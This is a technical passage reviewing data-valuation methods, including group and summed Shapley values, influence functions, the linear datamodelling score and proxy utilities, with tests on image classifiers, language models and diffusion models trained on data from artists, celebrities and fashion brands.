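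Lee and colleagues recommend summed values for audits like this one because their interpretation doesn't depend on an arbitrary choice of grouping. This is an advantage if the analyst has no particular grouping in mind. But if a clinic is deciding whether to collect data from a whole age band, grouping by age is not arbitrary, and a value based on adding patients one at a time may be less relevant.

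The finest grouping also gives weight to very small training sets. A tenth of the weight in each patient's point value goes to the patient's contribution to training sets of fewer than 35 patients. When the groups are age bands, the smallest nonempty training set has more than 100 patients. Part of the young band's lead could therefore come from regressions fitted to too few patients for anyone to use.

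*Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable* (2025) measures how much a person's payment changes under different reasonable choices of utility, including different default scores for very small training sets. On a credit dataset, switching from the worst default to the best raised the median person's payment by about five times the average payment, and some people's by up to 15 times the average. These changes didn't cancel out within groups, and someone who controls the utility could raise the total for a chosen demographic group. Summed values are stable when the analyst regroups the data, but they may change when the analyst makes other choices that may look just as harmless.

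The 30 repetitions in the diabetes experiment measure only the sampling error of the estimates. They all use the same training and test patients, so they don't show whether the young band would still rank first with a different test set.

### How accurate the estimates are

The summed values in these experiments are estimates. The main evidence for their accuracy is the test on artificial games, in which the algorithm of Lee and colleagues had a lower average error than seven others. For a game with n players, Lee and colleagues drew n² random sets of players. Each set adds a fixed amount to the utility only when all its members are present. The dividend d(T) is therefore known for every set T, and the true Shapley values can be calculated directly.

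The players formed four groups. Lee and colleagues' algorithm values one group at a time, so they had to divide its 20,000 utility evaluations among the four. The other algorithms estimate the value of every point and add up the values in each group, so they could use all 20,000 evaluations for every group. The error is averaged over the whole estimation, so it depends on how fast an algorithm converges as well as how accurate its final estimate is.

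Unlike in most training data, every interaction in these games is positive, so players reinforce one another and none are redundant. The test would be more informative for image generators if it included games with diminishing returns. The budget was also much larger than in the logo experiment.

### A stable value can still mispredict removal

The summed value is more stable under regrouping, but this does not show that it is closer to a group's real effect on the model. Many measures are stable in this way, including a rule that pays the same amount for every example, even though that rule does not depend on the model. When Burnat and Davidson tested it, a provider that split its data among three accounts received exactly 1.00 times its original payment.

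Like the summed value, a brand's leave-one-out effect doesn't depend on how the other brands are grouped, but the two can be very different. *Constraint-Data-Value-Maximization* describes clusters of interchangeable examples in which any one member supplies the full utility u. A brand that owns half a cluster has a summed value of u/2 under every grouping, but removing that half doesn't change the utility.

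In the three-image example, neither the group values nor the summed values are consistently closer to the effect of removal. With the two-of-three utility, the group values of A and B are 1 and 0, which are exactly the losses from removing them, while the summed values are 2/3 and 1/3. With the any-image utility, removing either brand alone causes no loss. A's group value of 1/2 is closer to zero than its summed value of 2/3, but B's group value of 1/2 is further from zero than its summed value of 1/3.

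There is even a sense in which group values must predict at least as well. Shapley values are the solution to a least-squares problem, which some of the rival algorithms use to estimate them. Among all values φ that add up to the total gain, they minimise

Σ w(S) × [ U(S) − U(∅) − Σ φ(i) ]²

The outer sum runs over every set S of players except the empty set and the full set, and the inner sum runs over the members of S. The weights w(S) depend only on the size of S. When the players are four brands, each set of one or three brands has twice the weight of a pair.

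When brands are the players, group values have the smallest weighted error of any values that add up to the same total. Summed values also add up to that total, so their error can't be smaller. By this measure, group values are therefore preferable for predicting how well a model trained on a combination of whole brands would do by adding up one number per brand. This holds for the average over all combinations, so summed values can still predict the effect of removing one particular brand more accurately.

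Lee and colleagues do not report comparing either value with the effect of removing a group, although this direct test would have required little extra work. The 64 models needed to calculate exact values for six groups already include the four that leave out one whole brand, and a ridge regression without the young patients takes almost no time to fit.

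## Whether summed single-example scores predict the effect of a group

Retraining a model without a brand's images directly measures their effect on the model. Each retraining takes time and money, so people studying many groups often score every training example once and add up the scores in each group. Several research teams have compared these sums with the measured effects of removing the groups. Most of them used influence functions, which estimate leave-one-out effects, rather than Shapley values.

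### What adding the scores assumes

Adding scores assumes that the effect of removing a group is the sum of the effects of removing its members one at a time. The dividends d(T), which split a utility into its interactions, show when this is true. When an image leaves the full training set, every term d(T) that involves it disappears. For a group G, therefore,

effect of removing G = Σ d(T)

sum of leave-one-out effects = Σ d(T) × |T ∩ G|

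where both sums run over the sets T that touch G. The sum of leave-one-out effects counts an interaction between two members of the group twice, although the utility loses it only once.

The two Starbucks photographs each raise the log-likelihood by 5 alone, but by only 7 together. Removing either one lowers it by 2, so their leave-one-out scores sum to 4, while removing both lowers it by 7. Adding the scores underestimates a group's effect when its members overlap and overestimates it when each depends on the others for its effect. Interactions between one member and any number of examples outside the group cause no error. Pair interactions within a group are enough to make the sum of leave-one-out effects wrong, although pair interactions never make a group Shapley value differ from the sum of its members' Shapley values.

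Influence functions add a second approximation. The influence of example i is

v · H⁻¹gᵢ

where gᵢ is the gradient of the example's training loss, v is the gradient of the quantity of interest, such as the loss on a test case, and H is the Hessian, a matrix that describes the curvature of the total training loss. The formula gives the effect of reducing the example's weight very slightly and extends it in a straight line to full removal. The influence of a group is then the sum of its members' influences by construction, even if the true effect is not.

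### Removing large groups from simple models

A linear approximation should be accurate enough for removing one patient in 20,000, but it may be less accurate for removing a hospital that supplied a quarter of the data. Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, tested group removals on five datasets, including hospital readmissions, spam and handwritten digits. For each dataset, they built 1,700 groups containing between 0.25% and 25% of the training examples. They made the test hard by choosing many groups whose members were similar or all had a strong influence on the same test case. They then retrained a logistic regression without each group.

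The predicted and actual effects ranked the groups in nearly the same order, with a Spearman correlation between 0.89 and 0.99. But the predicted sizes were often badly wrong, and usually too small.

The case of k identical copies of one example shows why. The actual effect of removing them is approximately

influence of the copies / (1 − k × c)

where k × c is roughly the share of the model's information about that kind of example that the copies supply. If they supply half of it, the true effect is about twice the prediction. If they supply nine tenths, it is about ten times the prediction. A group with a low summed score can therefore matter more than one with a high score, if little else in the data could replace it.

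The good ranking on these datasets is not guaranteed to hold on others. Koh and colleagues constructed artificial data on which the ranking failed, and other data on which predicted and actual effects had opposite signs. They could not explain why the predictions were so much better on real data.

They also looked at groups that arose naturally. In a language dataset, each group was the work of one crowdworker. The correlation between the summed scores and the actual effect of removing a group was between 0.77 and 0.86, depending on the genre of text. The number of examples a worker wrote did not predict that worker's influence. In a dataset about chemicals and diseases, each group contained the examples labelled by one automatic rule. A group's influence rose with its number of examples but not with the accuracy of its labels. This was partly because each rule gave only positive or only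 negative labels, so removing a large group changed the balance between the classes.

In *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions*, Basu, You and Feizi (2019) added a correction for large groups. The correction grows with the group's share of the data and with the difference between the group's curvature and that of the whole training set. In a logistic regression on handwritten digits, it raised the correlation between predicted and actual effects by more than 55% when they removed half of the training set. For groups of images of the same digit, the improvement was at least 15% at every group size. These tests mostly used a single misclassified test image.

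The correction did little to improve the estimates for neural networks. On a small network with two hidden layers, the original and corrected estimates were both too low, and neither correlated significantly with the actual effects.

### The linear datamodelling score

The most common test of attribution methods for neural networks is now the linear datamodelling score (LDS). Researchers draw m random subsets of the training data, usually all of the same size, and train a model on each. They then compare each model's measured behaviour with the sum of the scores of the examples it was trained on:

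LDS = rank correlation between U(Sⱼ) and Σ s(i), for j = 1, …, m

The sum runs over the examples i in the subset Sⱼ, and s(i) is the score of example i. The published figure is usually an average over many test cases.

*FrED* (2026), which presents an attribution method based on knowledge graphs, overstates what a high LDS shows when it says that the scores correctly capture each example's marginal contribution. If all subsets have the same size, adding a constant to every score adds the same amount to every subset's sum and leaves the LDS unchanged. Scores of 3 and 1 would divide a royalty 75 to 25, but adding 2 to each would change the division to 62.5 to 37.5, and the LDS can't show which is right.

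The LDS tests additive prediction, which the Shapley value was not designed to optimise. Shapley values do minimise a weighted squared error, but over subsets of every size and subject to adding up to the total. The LDS usually considers one size at a time and only the order of the results. Suppose image a alone has a utility of 6, b and c are worth nothing alone, and all three together have a utility of 9. The Shapley values are then 4.33, 2.33 and 2.33 if the pairs have these utilities:

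| Training set | Utility | Sum of Shapley values | Sum of leave-one-out effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| a and b | 6 | 6.67 | 4 |
| a and c | 6 | 6.67 | 4 |
| b and c | 8 | 4.67 | 6 |

On these three subsets, the Shapley values have an LDS of −1, the worst possible, and the leave-one-out effects have an LDS of 1, the best possible. The Shapley values give an example credit for being useful on its own, which may be reasonable in a royalty scheme but doesn't help rank pairs.

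A good LDS is also weak evidence that the scores predict the effect of removing a brand, because random subsets almost never leave out a whole brand. A random half of the 120 logo images contains about 15 from Starbucks, and the chance that it contains none is less than one in a billion. To test predictions about brands, researchers have to draw subsets that include or exclude all of a brand's images together.

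### Neural networks and language models

When summed scores poorly predict a group's effect on a neural network, the effects may not be additive, or the influence estimates may be bad. Ilyas and Engstrom (*MAGIC*, 2025) separated these explanations by differentiating through the entire training process, which gives the exact effect of a very small change in each example's weight. They also fixed the random choices in training, so that only the data could change the result.

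Adding up exact influences predicted the effect of small random removals very well. When Ilyas and Engstrom dropped a random 1% of the training set, the LDS was 0.96 for an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.25 for earlier methods. For the language model Gemma-2B, it was 0.97, while the earlier methods did no better than guessing. Since the earlier methods also added up influences but only approximated them, most of their error on these small removals must have come from the approximations.

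The predictions got worse as the removals grew towards 20% of the data, because a straight line fits less well further from the full training set. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) explains that a single calculation gives predictions for every subset, but uses only the slope at the full set. The calculation takes three to five times as long as training the model and has to be repeated for each new test case. The effect of removing a random 1% is also easy to predict, because the group contains a little of everything and the remaining data can replace most of what the model learned from it. The images of one brand, however, may be the only ones of their kind.

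*Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* reports tests on groups of very similar examples, where additive estimates should do worst. Its method adds a term for each pair of examples in the group:

effect of removing G ≈ sum of influences + ½ uᵀKu

Here u is the predicted total change in the model's parameters, and K is the curvature of the quantity of interest. If that quantity is a loss that curves upwards, the extra term is never negative, so removing a group raises the loss more, or lowers it less, than the sum predicts. Koh and colleagues found that their predictions were usually too small, except for groups whose removal was predicted to lower the test loss, and the extra term may help explain that exception.

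The tests covered six combinations of dataset and model, from logistic regression to an image network. The ordinary sum ranked groups well on handwritten digits, but in the harder cases its correlation with the effects measured by retraining was close to zero. Adding the pair term improved the correlation in all six combinations, by up to 0.67. Also adding the correction of Basu and colleagues either changed the results little or made them much worse.

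The pair term also helped to choose training data for the language model Llama-3.1-8B. From about 270,000 examples, each method selected 5% for a particular task:

| Selection method | Average over seven tasks | School maths problems |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 63.0 | 46.8 |
| Highest single influences | 57.3 | 19.4 |
| Influences with the pair term | 66.9 | 52.7 |

Choosing the examples with the highest individual scores was worse than choosing at random, probably because many of them were redundant. The pair term isn't always the best remedy, though. On the maths problems, choosing examples whose text resembled the task gave a score of about 58.

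High individual scores can still identify a group that matters. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used influence functions to find sentences that help language models learn a grammatical rule without being direct examples of it. For each of 15 grammatical phenomena, they retrained five models without these sentences. This always lowered accuracy more than removing a comparable random group did, by a median of 12 percentage points. The sentences therefore mattered as a group, but the result doesn't show that their summed scores predicted how much.

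*Under the Influence* used small versions of GPT-2 and deliberately examined behaviours likely to depend on specific training examples. It found that interactions between examples still affected these behaviours considerably. Behaviours that depend on many texts at once, such as a general writing style, are probably harder to attribute by adding single-example scores.

### Scoring a whole group at once

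*Generalized Group Data Attribution* (Ley, Srinivas and colleagues, 2024) scores groups directly to save computation. Standard influence functions need a separate gradient for every training example, while this method computes one gradient per group, using the group's total loss.

Computing a group's influence from the gradient of its summed loss doesn't make the scores sensitive to interactions. The gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients, so if the Hessian is the same, the group's influence equals the sum of its members' influences. Some versions also estimate the Hessian from group gradients, which can change the scores, but they still add across groups.

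The method was often 10 to 50 times faster. For TracIn, which adds up products of gradients from several stages of training, groups of 1,024 reduced the time on handwritten digits from 311 seconds to under 7. What the user loses is detail, because all members of a group get the same score. In a test of finding mislabelled examples in a text dataset, where 0.5 is the result of guessing, one kind of influence function gave these results:

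| Examples per group | Detection score | Time in seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.667 | 2,207 |
| 64 | 0.605 | 145 |
| 256 | 0.508 | 135 |

Increasing the group size from 64 to 256 examples saved only ten seconds and lost nearly all the remaining information. But coarser scores were sometimes more useful. When Ley and colleagues discarded the lowest-scoring half of CIFAR-10 and retrained the model, its accuracy was 90.7% if they had scored groups of 1,024 and 84.4% if they had scored single examples. Errors in the single-example scores may partly cancel within a group.

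The results depended heavily on the grouping. Grouping examples with similar gradients worked best, and the highest-scoring groups of 64 then contained only examples with positive scores. With random groups, about half the examples in the highest-scoring groups had negative scores. A developer who has to pay owners can't group examples by gradient, because ownership already determines the groups.

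In *Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) introduced AirRep, which learns from retraining experiments instead of estimating influence from gradients. They fine-tuned a language model with 500 million parameters separately on each of 10,000 random sets of 1,000 examples, and recorded how well each resulting model predicted a range of test texts. They then trained a much smaller network to represent each text as a list of numbers, so that the representations would rank the training sets correctly for each test text.

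AirRep scores a group by taking a weighted average of its members' representations, with more weight on those most relevant to the test text, whether positively or negatively. Adding an example changes the weights of all the others, so the group's score is not a sum of fixed individual scores. Strictly speaking, the test therefore no longer evaluates a linear model, but Sun, Liu and colleagues still call the rank correlation an LDS.

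On four datasets that AirRep had not seen in training, its average LDS was 0.26, compared with 0.18 for the best gradient method. AirRep scored 0.20 when it used a plain average instead of a weighted one. The original text representations scored 0.08, so about two thirds of the improvement came from learning better representations and about a third from the weighting. Once trained, AirRep was also about 80 times faster than the best gradient method. But a correlation of 0.26 is too low to settle a dispute between two owners over one text.

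AirRep's network learns to predict how well a model does after fine-tuning on a group alone, whereas a brand's leave-one-out effect measures how much the group adds to everyone else's data. Because the weights always add up to one, a group of 100 identical texts gets the same score as one copy. This matters little when all training sets have 1,000 examples, as in these experiments, but it makes scores hard to compare between large and small owners.

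### Shapley values from a single training run

*Data Shapley in One Training Run* introduces In-Run Data Shapley, which avoids retraining by valuing each example while the model trains. Each training step updates the model using a batch of examples. The utility of a subset of examples at one step is how much the loss on a chosen test text would fall if only the subset's members in that batch contributed to the update. Because Shapley values are linear, an example's value for the whole run is the sum of its values over all steps.

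Let v be the gradient of the test loss before the step, gᵢ the gradient of training example i, K the curvature of the test loss, and η the learning rate, which sets the size of the update. The reduction in loss is approximately

U(S) ≈ η Σ v · gᵢ − (η²/2) Σ gᵢᵀKgⱼ

The first sum runs over the examples in S, and the second over all ordered pairs in S, including each example paired with itself. This formula leads to two versions of the method.

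The first-order version keeps only the first sum. Each example then adds the same amount to the utility regardless of what else is in the batch, so the utility is additive. An example's value is η v · gᵢ, and a group's value is the sum of its members' values, whether the players are examples or groups.

The second-order version keeps both sums. Its dividends are

d({i}) = η v · gᵢ − (η²/2) gᵢᵀKgᵢ

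d({i, j}) = −η² gᵢᵀKgⱼ

and no larger set has one. With no interactions beyond pairs, group and summed values are equal at every step, and therefore over the whole run.

A developer who uses In-Run Data Shapley therefore doesn't have to choose between the two kinds of group value. But the equality comes from the approximation, not from the data, because the exact reduction in loss at a step can include interactions among three or more examples. In tests on GPT-2, the approximation error was generally below 10% for the first-order version and below 4% for the second-order version.

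The larger omission is that In-Run Data Shapley does not simulate how removing data would change later training steps. Every step starts from the model that was actually trained on all the data. If one publisher's texts had been absent from the beginning, the model would have reached a different state by step 1,000, and the other publishers' texts would have had different gradients. In-Run Data Shapley's value for a group can equal the sum of its members' values under every grouping, even when group and summed values based on retraining differ widely.

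The advantage is speed. The first-order version takes almost no longer than ordinary training, and the second-order version takes about twice as long. This made it possible to value the pretraining data of a small GPT-2 model trained on the Pile, a large text collection that has 16 domains once copyrighted material is removed.

For a mathematical test text, arXiv papers received a much larger share of the total value than their share of the data. General web pages had a positive value at the start of training, then a negative one, and finally a value near zero. The proposed explanation is that the model first learns basic grammar and common knowledge from these pages, which help with any text. A single value for the whole run would hide this change. The percentages of total value leave out domains whose total was negative, so they don't show how much harm those domains did.

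About 16% of the training texts had negative second-order values for the Pile's general validation set. A model retrained without them needed around 25% fewer steps to reach the same test loss. This supports using low scores to identify a group worth removing, but the published comparison doesn't show whether the sum of those scores predicted the size of the improvement.

Another experiment concerned credit for texts that share a topic but not their wording. For a new story about a musician, a Wikipedia passage about a different musician ranked about 142nd among some 320,000 training texts, while a search based on shared words ranked it about 20,900th. The paper cites this as a reason to pay authors even when a model doesn't copy them. The ranking shows that the passage pushed the model in a direction that helped with the story, but not that the model would have done worse without it, since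 it could have learned much the same from thousands of other texts.

### Why the values of single examples are noisy

Ghorbani, Kim and Zou (2020) note in *A Distributional Framework for Data Valuation* that the Shapley values of single examples typically shrink in inverse proportion to the size of the dataset. This is almost unavoidable when performance is measured by accuracy, because efficiency requires the values to sum to the total gain, and accuracy can't exceed 100%. If 50,000 images raise a classifier's accuracy from 10% to 90%, their average value is 0.0016 percentage points. The randomness of training doesn't shrink in the same way. A difference of only 0.1 percentage points between two runs on the same data is still about 60 times the average value of an image.

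Wang and Jia (2022), in *Data Banzhaf*, estimated the values of the same CIFAR-10 images five times, changing only the random choices in training. For 20 images, five of which had wrong labels, the average rank correlation between runs was 0.038 for Shapley values and 0.001 for leave-one-out effects. The ranking from one run barely predicted the ranking from another, and the values of mislabelled and correctly labelled images overlapped heavily.

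Summing noisy single-example scores makes a group's effect easier to detect, but removing the whole group at once makes it easier still. Suppose 100 images each add 0.01 percentage points of accuracy without interacting, and a comparison between two trained models has a typical random error of 0.2 points. If each image is tested separately and the errors are independent, the summed effect is 1 point, with a typical error of 2 points. Removing all 100 images at once measures the same 1-point effect with a typical error of 0.2 points.

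| Method | Comparisons | True effect | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove one image | 1 | 0.01 | 0.2 |
| Remove each image separately and add the effects | 100 | 1 | 2 |
| Remove all 100 images together | 1 | 1 | 0.2 |

The 100 errors in the second row partly cancel, so their sum is only ten times as large as a single error, but that is still twice the true effect. Removing all the images together gives a far clearer answer from one comparison. To match that accuracy by adding single effects, a researcher would have to repeat each of the 100 comparisons 100 times. The same reasoning favours treating whole groups as the players in a Shapley value.

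A different semivalue can reduce the problem. Wang and Jia prove that the Banzhaf value tolerates larger errors in the utility than any other semivalue before two clearly different examples could swap ranks. This worst-case guarantee covers the ranking of examples, not the effect of removing a group.

Fixing the random choices, as Ilyas and Engstrom do, removes the noise, but the scores then describe how one particular model would have differed with other data, not how the training method behaves on average. These scores suit an investigation of a model already in use. For a licence covering models that a developer will retrain every few months, average behaviour is more relevant, and estimating it requires more than one random seed.

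## Tests with many contributors to image generators: artists, celebrities and fashion brands

With 258 artists as players, there are more than 10⁷⁷ possible training sets, so group Shapley values can't be computed exactly in practice. Researchers can estimate them from a few hundred sampled sets of artists, but they still have to train a separate model for each set. In two studies, a University of Washington laboratory looks for a substitute for training all these models and tests its estimates on models trained without any images from certain contributors.

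Lin, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *An Efficient Framework for Crediting Data Contributors of Diffusion Models*, studied three image generators:

| Players | Training images | Model | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 image classes | 10,000 | Small diffusion model | Inception Score of 10,240 generated images |
| 50 celebrities | 895 | Larger diffusion model | Diversity of 1,024 generated faces |
| 258 Post-Impressionist artists | 5,000 | Stable Diffusion, fine-tuned with LoRA | Aesthetic score at the 90th percentile of 50 generated images |

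The classes come from CIFAR-100, and each stands for the work of one labeller. The Inception Score is high when an image classifier classifies each picture with high confidence and the pictures cover many classes. The researchers measured diversity by sorting the generated faces into 20 clusters and calculating the entropy, which is highest when the faces are spread evenly across the clusters. The aesthetic score is a model's prediction of how attractive people would find a picture. Taking the 90th percentile imitates a user who generates many pictures and keeps the best.

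These utilities measure a model's output as a whole, so an artist can have a high value even if no generated picture resembles their work. Wang and colleagues instead divided the credit for particular pictures.

### Pruning and short fine-tuning in place of retraining

Lin and colleagues call their shortcut sparsified fine-tuning. It works as follows:

1. Train a model on everyone's data.
2. Prune it by removing some of its weights, and fine-tune what remains on all the data until it works well again.
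3. For each sampled set of contributors, fine-tune the pruned model briefly on their data alone.
4. Generate images with each resulting model, calculate the utility, and estimate the Shapley values from these results by weighted least squares.

Step 3 took 1,000 training steps for the classes, 500 for the celebrities and 200 for the artists. Training the class and celebrity models from scratch took 20,000 steps.

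The pruned model has already learned from the contributors who are supposed to be absent, and brief fine-tuning may not remove their influence. Lin and colleagues prove that with a convex loss and unlimited fine-tuning, the only remaining error comes from pruning. Image generators don't have convex losses, and the fine-tuning lasted only 200 steps, so the case for the method depends on experiments. More fine-tuning generally brought the experimental results closer to those of full retraining.

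Two other ways of making a model forget did much worse than sparsified fine-tuning. The researchers compared each method's images with those from properly retrained models, using the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which measures how much two collections of images differ. The distance was 25.5 for sparsified fine-tuning, 101.3 for a method based on influence functions, and 185.9 for one that raises the loss on the absent data.

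Training and image generation for one set took about 18 minutes for the classes, 23 for the celebrities and 11 for the artists. This was 5, 10 and 19 times as fast as full retraining. Most of the time saved came from the short fine-tuning. Pruning roughly halved the remaining time for the celebrities but barely reduced it for the artists.

### Scores for classes, celebrities and artists

The main test was the linear datamodelling score (LDS), the rank correlation between added-up scores and the results of retraining. Each test set contained half of the contributors, with all of their images. The scores are in percent:

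| Method | Classes | Celebrities | Artists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values, sparsified fine-tuning | 61.5 | 26.3 | 61.4 |
| Shapley values, full retraining | 70.6 | 28.6 | 52.3 |
| Leave-one-out effects | 30.7 | −1.2 | 3.7 |
| Best summed gradient method | 11.4 | 10.2 | 11.3 |
| Best simple measure, such as pixel similarity | 11.3 | 21.7 | 24.9 |

The 61.4 for artists is doubtful, because elsewhere the paper gives that figure for fine-tuning without pruning and 51.6 for sparsified fine-tuning. Both figures are more than twice that of the best simple measure.

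Full retraining scored hardly better for celebrities, so the shortcut doesn't explain the low score. The score moved between 19 and 35 without settling as the number of retrained models grew from 100 to 500, so the cause may be too few sampled sets. Sparsified fine-tuning's lead over simpler methods isn't secure either. When the test sets contained three quarters of the celebrities, it scored 24.1, slightly below the 24.8 for pixel similarity.

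The gradient methods add up scores for single images, but their poor results may have another cause. These methods estimate how training images affect the model's loss on generated images, or a similar quantity, while the utility here is an Inception Score or an aesthetic score.

Leave-one-out effects avoid this mismatch because they use the right utility and remove a whole contributor. They scored 30.7 for the classes, well above the gradient methods, and Shapley values doubled that by averaging over many sets. Leave-one-out effects were almost useless for the artists, presumably because removing one of 258 artists changes the output less than a new random seed does. Lin and colleagues did not compute summed Shapley values, so their results don't show whether group or summed values predict better.

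Banzhaf values from full retraining scored only 37.1, 6.8 and 16.2. Exact Banzhaf values should predict these test sets well, because with many players most sets contain about half of them, as the test sets did. The low scores probably come from errors in the estimates.

### Removing the highest-ranked contributors

Lin and colleagues also retrained each model without the 40% of contributors that a method ranked highest. The better the method, the more the utility should fall.

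| Method that chose the contributors | Classes | Celebrities | Artists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparsified fine-tuning | −23.2% | −7.8% | −1.9% |
| Best alternative tested | −17.3% | −6.6% | −1.3% |

The result for artists is weak. Removing about 103 artists from the fine-tuning data lowered the aesthetic score by less than 2%. Stable Diffusion could already produce attractive paintings before this fine-tuning, and the remaining 155 artists could make up for much of what was removed. The 90th percentile of 50 images also depends on only a few pictures, so it is noisy.

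A score above 50 is compatible with a loss below 2%, because the ranking of the artists may be roughly right even though it makes very little difference. Converting these values into royalty shares would hide how little difference it makes, as it did for the logos that no owner had supplied.

Leaving out the lowest-ranked contributors improved the scores of the other two models. Keeping only the top 60% of classes raised the Inception Score by 17%, and keeping only the top 60% of celebrities raised diversity by 20%. The highest-ranked classes included motorcycles, buses and lawnmowers, which the classifier recognises with more confidence than most. The highest-ranked celebrities tended to come from smaller demographic clusters, as expected when the utility rewards an even spread.

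### A proxy that needs no further training

*SurrogateSHAP* removes the extra training. Its largest test uses FLUX.1, a text-to-image model with 12 billion parameters, which the researchers fine-tuned on 4,468 product photographs from 100 fashion brands. They also reused the 20 classes and the 258 artists, with different models.

The method requires prompts that identify the contributor, such as a brand name followed by a description of a shirt. In the same team's audit of dermatology images, the prompts named the hospital. The first stage estimates the utility of a set of brands:

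1. Take the finished model, trained on all 100 brands.
2. Draw prompts that belong to the brands in the set, each as often as it occurs in the training data. If the set contains one brand with 60 photographs and another with 20, three quarters of the prompts name the first brand.
3. Generate an image from each prompt and calculate the utility of the whole collection.

The result is a proxy for the utility of a model trained only on those brands. The researchers repeated this for 800 sets of brands, 700 sets of artists and 600 sets of classes.

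In the second stage, they fitted a sum of decision trees that predicts the proxy utility from which contributors are in the set. Each tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether brand A is in the set, and outputs a number. Each new tree corrects errors left by the earlier ones.

Exact Shapley values are easy to calculate for such a formula. Suppose one branch of a tree adds 0.3 if brand A is present and brand B is absent. If the brands are added in random order, A comes before B half the time. In those orders, adding A raises the total by 0.3 and adding B lowers it by 0.3. In the other orders, this branch adds nothing. The branch therefore contributes 0.15 to A's value and −0.15 to B's.

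More generally, suppose a branch adds a number w if p particular brands are present and q others are absent. Then

each of the p brands gets w × (p − 1)! q! / (p + q)!

each of the q brands gets −w × p! (q − 1)! / (p + q)!

Shapley values are linear, so a brand's value is the sum of its values over all branches of all trees. The TreeSHAP algorithm computes this sum without going through all 2¹⁰⁰ sets of brands. The values are exact for the fitted formula, but any error in the trees or the proxy also affects them.

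The trees fitted the proxy utilities better than an additive formula did. On held-out sets, their mean squared error was 64% lower for the artists, 78% lower for the Inception Score of the classes, and about 20% and 40% lower for the brands' two utilities.

In artificial games with ten players and strong interactions, the trees gave Shapley values with an error of 0.010 after 512 evaluations, compared with 0.085 for the usual least-squares method. When the artificial utility was purely additive, least squares was far more accurate. Ten players have only 1,024 subsets, and the trees were given half that number of evaluations. For the fashion brands, they were trained on 800 sets out of about 10³⁰.

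### How close the proxy comes to trained models

The researchers compared the proxy with trained models on 100 sets of contributors. They also trained models twice on the same data with different random seeds, which shows how much error to expect even from real training. Each error is a fraction of the range of the utility:

| Players | Error between seeds | Error of sparsified fine-tuning | Error of the proxy | Minutes per set, training | Minutes per set, proxy |
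|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classes | 0.053 | 0.150 | 0.071 | 234 | 11 |
| Artists | 0.082 | 0.166 | 0.124 | 129 | 11 |
| Fashion brands | 0.116 | 0.296 | 0.265 | 105 | 35 |

The proxy was nearly as accurate as training a second model for the classes, but for the brands its error was more than twice the variation between seeds. Based on these times, the proxy was about 22, 12 and 3 times as fast as training, close to the 23.4, 12.8 and 2.9 that *SurrogateSHAP* reports. The saving was smallest for FLUX.1, where generating the images takes up much of the time.

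The proxy also ranked the sets of classes in nearly the same order as trained models did, with a correlation of 0.98 for FID and 0.94 for the Inception Score. The correlation was lower for the artists (0.59) and for the brands (0.50 for diversity and 0.44 for LPIPS, a measure of how different the generated images look from the training images).

The classes were an easier test than these figures suggest, because the sampling favours very small and very large sets, and both utilities depend heavily on how many classes appear in the output. A collection of images from two classes will score worse than one from 18, however good the images are.

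### What the proxy leaves out

The proxy assumes that leaving out the other brands barely changes how one brand's images look. *SurrogateSHAP* states this as a condition on pairs of images. Give the finished model and a model trained on fewer brands the same prompt and the same initial noise. If the two images differ by at most ε on average, measured by features relevant to the utility, then

|true utility − proxy utility| ≤ L × ε

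where L limits how fast the utility can change as the features change.

This assumption excludes anything that brands teach the model about one another's products. Suppose brand B's photographs teach the model to draw fabric well, and brand A's teach it nothing new. The utility is the average quality of the pictures, which is 4 for the base model and 6 for a model that has learned about fabric:

| Source of the utilities | Neither brand | A only | B only | Both | A's value | B's value |
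|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained models | 4 | 4 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| Proxy | 4 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 1 | 1 |

The proxy gives A half of the credit because the finished model draws A's shirts well, even though it learned how from B's data. The proxy would also predict no loss of quality if B withdrew, but quality would fall from 6 to 4.

For the artists, whose utility is the average aesthetic score, the proxy can be written as a short formula. Let nᵢ be the number of artist i's training images, and aᵢ the average score of the finished model's pictures under that artist's name. Then

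proxy utility of S = Σ nᵢaᵢ / Σ nᵢ

where both sums run over the artists in S. These two numbers for each artist determine all the proxy values, apart from the score of the empty set. Anyone who had scored enough pictures for each artist once could calculate the utility of every set without generating any more.

The formula isn't additive, because each new artist reduces the weight of the others in the average, and all its interactions come from this dilution. A proxy of this kind measures each artist's part in the mix of outputs. Because the finished model never changes, the proxy can't show whether two artists' paintings are redundant for training or useful only together.

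Measured differences between images suggest the assumption is reasonable for some data. On the LPIPS scale, images from the finished model and from models trained on data from fewer contributors differed by 0.108 for classes, 0.458 for artists and 0.301 for brands. Images from two models trained on the same data with different seeds differed by 0.098, 0.337 and 0.267, so much of the change in individual images was random.

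Random changes tend to average out over many images, but systematic ones don't. For the brands' LPIPS utility, the proxy's error correlated at 0.90 with how much the images changed. *SurrogateSHAP* rightly treats this as support for the error bound, but it also means that the proxy is least reliable for the sets where training on fewer brands changes the images most.

The definition of the utility also favours the proxy. When the researchers train a model on some of the artists, they prompt it only with those artists' names, so leaving out an artist changes the test as well as the model. In their logo experiment, Lee and colleagues used the same 80 test logos whichever brands were in the training set. A company whose customers will keep asking for every kind of picture needs a fixed test like that, and the proxy's scores don't show how well it would do on one.

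### Scores against other methods

*SurrogateSHAP* had the highest LDS on all five utilities when the test sets contained half of the contributors. The scores are again in percent:

| Method | Classes, Inception Score | Classes, FID | Artists, aesthetic score | Brands, diversity | Brands, LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy with trees | 79.7 | 51.2 | 39.0 | 32.4 | 42.6 |
| Sparsified fine-tuning | 40.0 | −14.1 | 18.9 | 20.3 | 18.6 |
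| Leave-one-out effects | 48.3 | 34.8 | −0.2 | −3.9 | −1.5 |
| Best summed gradient method | 24.7 | 13.6 | 6.6 | 17.6 | 18.5 |

As in the earlier study, leave-one-out effects did fairly well with 20 contributors and failed with 100 or more. The summed gradient methods did better on the brands than on the artists, and they came close to sparsified fine-tuning on both brand utilities.

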